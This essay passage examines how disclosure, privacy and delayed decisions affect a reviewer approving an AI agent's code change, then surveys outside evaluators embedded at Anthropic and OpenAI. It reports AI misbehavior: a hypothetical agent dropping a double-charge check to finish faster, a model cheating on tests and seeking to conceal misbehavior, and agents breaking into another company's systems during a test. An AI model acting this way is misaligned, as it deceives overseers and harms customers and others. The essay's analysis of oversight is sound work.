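On the other hand, rejecting bad work is part of the reviewer's job. If he sends back 30 of every 100 proposals for ordinary faults, one more rejection reveals little about whom he distrusts, but if he usually sends back only two, a rejection is more likely to look like a sign of distrust. The pressure to approve should therefore be worst where approval has become a formality, although this follows from the signaling argument and not from an experiment.

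### A change that needs approval

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to maintain an online shop. The developer responsible for the agent asks it to speed up the checkout page. The agent rewrites some code and sends the change to a reviewer, recommending approval. It tells the reviewer that the code passed every test and discloses that its own score depends on finishing the task.

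The reviewer notices that the new code leaves out a check that kept the shop from charging customers twice. Removing the check helped make the page faster, and no test covers it. He should send the change back, but the developer sits across from him, and on Friday she will show her managers how many tasks the agent has completed.

### When the agent discloses its own incentive

This arrangement most resembles the personal disclosures in the die-roll experiments, which raised compliance with bad advice. Applying that result to the agent is a large step, because the agent has no prize to lose. Disclosing the interest behind an AI's advice also didn't detectably raise compliance in the experiments with the bank's chatbot and the sponsored books. But the sentence about the agent's score may remind the reviewer that the developer needs completed tasks, and he could then feel pressure to help her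 even though she hasn't asked for anything.

The admission may prompt a new reviewer to be careful, but it doesn't help him decide which changes to check if the agent attaches it to every one. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and all 100 come with the admission. A change with the admission then has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, the same as if the agent had never included it.

The admission also comes from the system whose reliability is in doubt. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

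METR estimates the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the gap shows how misleading a count of finished tasks can be.

OpenAI had also told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. A model that does this could admit to an innocuous incentive and leave out a more serious one. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behavior, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. A reviewer who reads a frank message has a similar problem, because either an honest or a deceptive system could have written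 it.

Disclosure can also make people less careful. The reviewer may take the sentence as a sign of competence, as the blogger's readers seem to have done with her disclosure. The company may feel that announcing the incentive has dealt with it. The company could instead change the incentive, for example by lowering the agent's score whenever a reviewer finds a missing check. Even then, the agent would have a reason to hide missing checks, so someone would still need to read the code.

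### When an independent evaluator reports the incentive

The agent's message might not mention the score, and the reviewer might instead read about it in an outside evaluator's report. In the die-roll research, recipients followed bad advice less often when they learned of the conflict from a note than when the adviser disclosed it. But the developer would know about the report, and a note helped less when the adviser knew about it. The idea that a report about an agent would relieve pressure from its developer is an inference. The report might do less than the note did, because the reviewer would still be sitting across from the developer.

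But an evaluator can also measure how often the incentive leads to bad work, which is information the notes in the experiments didn't include. Suppose it examines 1,000 changes that the agent marked as finished and finds that 60 had lost a safety check. Fifty of those were among the 200 changes meant to make something faster. The reviewer now knows that a change of this kind has a 25 percent chance of lacking a check, compared with about 1 percent for the others (10 of 800). When he sends one back, he can cite the report without mentioning the developer's motives.

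To find this out, the evaluator needs access to the company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some failures. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

Evaluators need time as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'.

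### When the developer isn't watching

The reviewer could also make his decision while the developer is out of the room. Die-roll recipients who chose alone were less likely to follow bad advice after a disclosure, even though the adviser would later find out what they chose, as the developer would. But those advisers were strangers, so it is an inference that privacy would help as much between people who share an office. Withholding the reviewer's name from the developer might help more, although in a team of four she could probably guess it.

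Private decisions weaken accountability. If nobody knows who approved a change, the reviewer doesn't have to answer for it when customers are charged twice, and could approve everything without reading it. The company can prevent much of this by having reviewers record their reasons and asking a manager with no stake in the agent to read them. Many academic journals do something similar. The editor knows who the reviewer is, but authors see only the comments.

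A reviewer who decides alone may also miss a good explanation. If the agent moved the check to another part of the code, for example, the reviewer would be rejecting a sound change. He could send the developer written questions before deciding, though her answers might bring back some of the pressure.

### When the reviewer can revise the decision the next day

Many die-roll recipients abandoned bad advice when they could revise their choice alone. They did so within minutes, so we can only infer that a reviewer would benefit from waiting overnight. If the new checkout code goes live immediately, the shop may charge customers twice before the reviewer reconsiders, and he would then have to admit a mistake to withdraw his approval. The company would do better to hold the change until he confirms his approval.

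Holding every change for a day would slow the company down. A team that approves 40 changes a day would always have about 40 waiting, and delaying an urgent security repair could leave the shop exposed for another night. The company could instead hold only the changes that affect payments or are hard to reverse, which might be 2 of the 40. Someone would have to decide which changes those are, and a developer with a deadline has a reason to argue that her change shouldn't be held.

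### Outside evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

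By the end of November, both companies had signed up evaluators, on very different terms. The table gives four examples, based mainly on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
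|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
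| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks, from early December, on a handful of models and selected internal tests | Results on released models only, with possible redactions; it can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

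OpenAI also has agreements with METR, which will examine its largest training run of one kind, and with Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

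The limits on conversations matter most here, because an employee with doubts about a model is in much the same position as the reviewer. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so the employee can't raise a concern with the evaluators in private. METR had proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff.

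Employees may also fear for their jobs. While OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with evaluators, it fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

### Do evaluators soften their findings?

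Evaluators can feel pressure too. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, so an organization that writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Evaluators who work inside the company get better evidence, but they also share an office with the people whose work they may have to criticize. In the die-roll experiments, the researchers who delivered the note lost nothing by doing so, whereas a real evaluator who spares the reviewer an awkward task may have to take on that task themselves.

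Financial auditing has a similar problem. Sah and colleagues mention efforts to split accounting firms into separate auditing and consulting companies, and a US rule that makes companies disclose how much they pay their auditors for other services. These measures show that policymakers worried about auditors' independence, but not how often auditors softened their findings. The research on journal peer reviewers doesn't settle that question either, because it didn't test whether reviewers went easier on people they knew. The US rule is also a form of disclosure, so it warns investors but doesn't make it any easier for an auditor to criticize a client.

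Some of the new AI evaluators have similar ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in those companies. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay one evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

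METR's reports offer some direct evidence about whether evaluators soften their findings. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public therefore shouldn't rely on the report as formal oversight. The claim about conclusions and tone is METR's account of its own conduct, and it covers only changes made in response to OpenAI's review. An evaluator who wants to protect a relationship might soften the first draft before any review, perhaps without realizing it.

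ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding could have embarrassed Anthropic, because Amodei had recently called for the industry to slow down. Publishing it suggests that METR was willing to report unwelcome conclusions, though this one may not have been very unwelcome, since Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

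According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers still can't judge whether its conclusions were milder than the evidence justified.
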